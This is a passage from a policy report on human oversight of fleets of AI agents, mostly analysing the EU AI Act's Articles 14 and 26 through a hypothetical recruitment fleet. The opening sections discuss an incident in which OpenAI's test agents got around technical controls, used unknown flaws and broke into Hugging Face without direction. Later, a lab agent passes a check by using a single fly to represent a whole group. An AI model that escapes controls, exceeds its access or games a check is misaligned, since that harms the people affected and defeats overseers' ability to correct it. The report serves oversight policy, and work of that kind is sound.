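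False alarms would take up on-call staff's time. If one agent in 1,000 triggers a false alarm each day, a fleet of 20,000 produces 20 a day, which take ten hours to investigate at 30 minutes each. Staff might then start dismissing alerts by habit, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page. The test would no longer keep running until someone responds, but an unanswered false alarm would end it unnecessarily.

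### Slowing the agents down

People could also keep up better if agents worked more slowly. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling large parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. The amount of work each agent was allowed to do also mattered. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer.

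Slower agents give people more time only after somebody has noticed a problem. The agents' own activity triggered the alert on 19 July, so at a quarter of the speed the alert would also have come later. Slowing the agents would have helped most after 27 June, when people had a warning but misjudged it.

Shorter runs also make a poorer test. OpenAI allowed so much reasoning to find the limit of its models' abilities, and a company that stops its agents early may release a model without discovering what it can do. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and in August was still holding back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. It expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and a pause at one company does not slow their development.

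### The incident as a warning

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It says capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, also calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring in places. It describes the break-in as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may have been rare in July, but each part is common. Companies want agents that persist and work together, and any large set of tasks probably includes some impossible ones.

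It is debatable how far OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The agents used previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May and use a message board in June. The company concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

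## The legal duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

At OpenAI, nobody with the power to stop the tests seems to have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to decide in advance who will oversee an AI system and to give those people the power to intervene. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its oversight duties do not start until December 2027.

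### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. They fall on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use it in their work.

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which lists what the overseers must be able to do:

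- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Each item applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or describe measures for the deployer to carry out.

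According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

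### Who has to comply, and when

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and covers AI used as a safety component in products that need an outside safety assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III purposes and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

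The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A private company that starts using a recruitment system in November 2027 might therefore avoid them for years. This may be harder with agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, and a new model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

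The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the general definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

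Most of the fleets described in earlier sections would probably fall outside Article 14. An engineer's twelve coding agents could delete a customer database, but writing software is not a high-risk purpose under the Act. The number of agents running at once does not affect the classification either.

Companies can still take on the duties without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk if its provider markets it for all kinds of work and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A business that repurposes an ordinary office agent to screen job applicants may itself become the provider and take on the provider's design duties.

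### Five hundred agents and three reviewers

Suppose a recruitment agency buys a system of 500 agents that read job applications, check qualifications and reject unsuitable candidates, and three employees oversee them. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

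If each agent assesses four applications an hour, the fleet handles 16,000 in an eight-hour day. The three reviewers have 24 working hours between them, or 5.4 seconds per application. At a more realistic six minutes each, they can review 240 applications a day, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Reviewing all 16,000 at that pace would take 200 people.

Three people can meet the requirement to understand the system, because all 500 agents share one design and its limits only have to be learned once. The provider has to supply usable information, and the agency has to train the reviewers. The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty, under which companies had to make their staff knowledgeable about AI and now only have to support their learning. But Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act, shows that overseers of high-risk systems must still have the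 necessary training.

**Detecting anomalies.** If the reviewers choose their 240 applications at random and recognise every fault they see, they have a 91 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one application in 100 on the first day. If the fault affects one in 1,000, the chance is 21 per cent, and it harms about 16 applicants a day until someone notices. Software that tracks all 16,000 results would help more. For example, if the agents misread the grades on a foreign diploma, each rejection might look reasonable, but a chart would show that they had rejected everyone with that diploma.

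**Staying aware of automation bias.** The provider could display a warning about the bias, and the agency could cover it in training. In the experiments described earlier, training and instructions did not prevent the bias, so reviewers can be aware of it and still approve bad decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) finds that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between providers and deployers. Planted errors would show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but Article 14 doesn't mention such tests.

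To interpret an agent's score of 62 for an applicant, the reviewer has to know whether the number is a probability, a ranking or a count of matching skills. Good documentation can explain this. The reviewer spends most of the six minutes working out whether the applicant deserved the score.

**Overriding decisions.** The reviewers can reverse any rejection they examine if the job is still open. Holding rejections for two days before sending them would make this easier, but it would not let the reviewers examine more of them. If the agents reject 12,800 people a day and 1 per cent of those rejections are wrong, 128 people a day lose a fair chance at a job. Reviewers who spent the whole day on rejections would find two or three of those mistakes. Article 26 may help a little, because applicants who know that software assessed them can complain, and complaints point reviewers to likely mistakes.

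The ability to stop the system is the easiest requirement for a recruitment fleet to meet, since applications can wait safely in a queue. The stop button has to halt the whole fleet, because a reviewer can't halt 500 agents one by one. A reviewer who needs a director's permission to press it arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

### No ratio and no minimum time

The agency must therefore have trained overseers who can override and stop the agents. But neither article limits the number of agents per overseer, sets a minimum time per decision or fixes a share of decisions that a person must review. It is also unclear whether 500 copies of an agent count as one system or 500. Counting them as one seems more natural, since they share a design and instructions, but three overseers would then seem like more than enough.

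According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the Act requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. This rule applies to every match, so staffing has to grow with the number of matches. If each person takes three minutes per match, 1,000 matches a day require 100 hours of work. The Act sets no minimum time for these checks, so two people could each confirm a match in two seconds.

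A lawyer arguing against the recruitment agency would rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14 and the words "necessary support" in Article 26. The lawyer would say that three people who see 1.5 per cent of decisions cannot oversee the system effectively and have too little support. The agency could reply that Article 14 requires the ability to oversee the system, not a review of each decision, and that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

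The agency has the stronger argument on individual reviews. (The EU's data protection law separately restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people.) But the agency's reviewers must still be able to detect anomalies, and 240 random checks a day are a poor way to do that, so its case would depend heavily on its monitoring software. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

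The provider could also set a ratio in its instructions for use. Deployers must follow those instructions, and their freedom to organise resources applies to carrying out the oversight measures the instructions describe. If the instructions called for one reviewer per 20 agents, the agency would probably need 25 reviewers. Few providers will volunteer such a ratio while competitors advertise systems that need very few staff.

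It is unclear whether lawmakers should set a ratio of agents to reviewers themselves. The agency has about 167 agents per reviewer, compared with about 43 vehicles per assistant at Waymo, but neither figure measures how often a machine needs help or how long the help takes. A ratio is also easy to evade. If the law required one reviewer for every 50 agents, the agency would need ten reviewers, but it could run 250 agents at twice the speed, process the same 16,000 applications and employ only five. A rule that reviewers must catch a minimum share of planted errors would be much harder to evade.

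### Guidance and standards in 2026

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, so they do not address these questions. They are also not binding. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among the Commission's plans for 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which runs to late July, does not list them among the published documents.

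Technical standards may matter more in practice, because a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in July that these standards were running late. A standard on oversight could require providers to measure how many decisions a reviewer can handle before accuracy drops. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but a national guide can't add a binding ratio to an EU law.

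### Whether the duty protects people or companies

Critics think a duty of human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage.

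Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Under the same standard of evidence, the recruitment agency would have to test its three reviewers on realistic cases before rejecting anyone. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment system normally assesses for itself whether the design allows effective oversight.

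Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar criticism of agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. (Passi also co-wrote two of the studies discussed earlier.) They studied a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was close enough to pass, but a researcher later found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. A recruitment agent could likewise produce a sensible shortlist by an unacceptable method, and a reviewer who checked only the shortlist would approve it.

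Checking the method takes far longer. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes.

They warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. They argue that an employer that requires oversight should also provide dedicated time, training and staff for it, and specify who can halt an agent or revoke its access.

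Article 14 avoids part of Passi and Singh's general criticism of the "human in the loop". They object to a pause button for users who can't tell when to press it, but Article 14 also requires that overseers understand the system and can interpret its output. Of the conditions they list, the Act leaves only time and staffing vague. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and consider the Act's whole approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

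The best defence of the duty is that without it, the recruitment agency could run its 500 agents with no reviewers. Under Article 26, the agency must pay for some oversight and give somebody the authority to stop the fleet. The agency, not the individual reviewer, bears the duty and faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. That should make it harder to blame only a junior employee, at least in dealings with the regulator. If the logs record when reviewers opened and approved each case, an investigator can also see that someone approved 600 rejections in an hour.

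Regulators don't have to accept three names on an organisation chart as proof of oversight, and Green's objection would be hard to answer if they did. The word "effectively" gives them grounds to ask how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and a company with no answer would have trouble defending its staffing.

### Limits built into software, and a British proposal

Another approach is to build legal limits into the systems that agents act through. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent and linking it to a legally responsible person or company. While the agent worked, software would check its actions against machine-readable contracts and laws, and the responsible party could revoke its authority.

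In the recruitment example, the email system could block any rejection that cited no requirement from the job advertisement, and block all rejections if their number suddenly doubled. Such checks cover all 16,000 applications and aren't affected by fatigue, so they suit a fleet much better than three reviewers do. But they share a weakness with other codified expertise, because software can confirm that a rejection cites a requirement but not that the agent judged the applicant fairly against it. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice as one of their open questions.

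On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

A G20 compact could reach further than the EU's law because the G20 includes the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models. But its principles would not bind a recruitment agency until a country wrote them into law, and "humans must keep control" is even less specific than Article 14. The part on disclosing incidents may be more useful for fleets, because regulators have very little data on how many agents a person was supervising when something went wrong.
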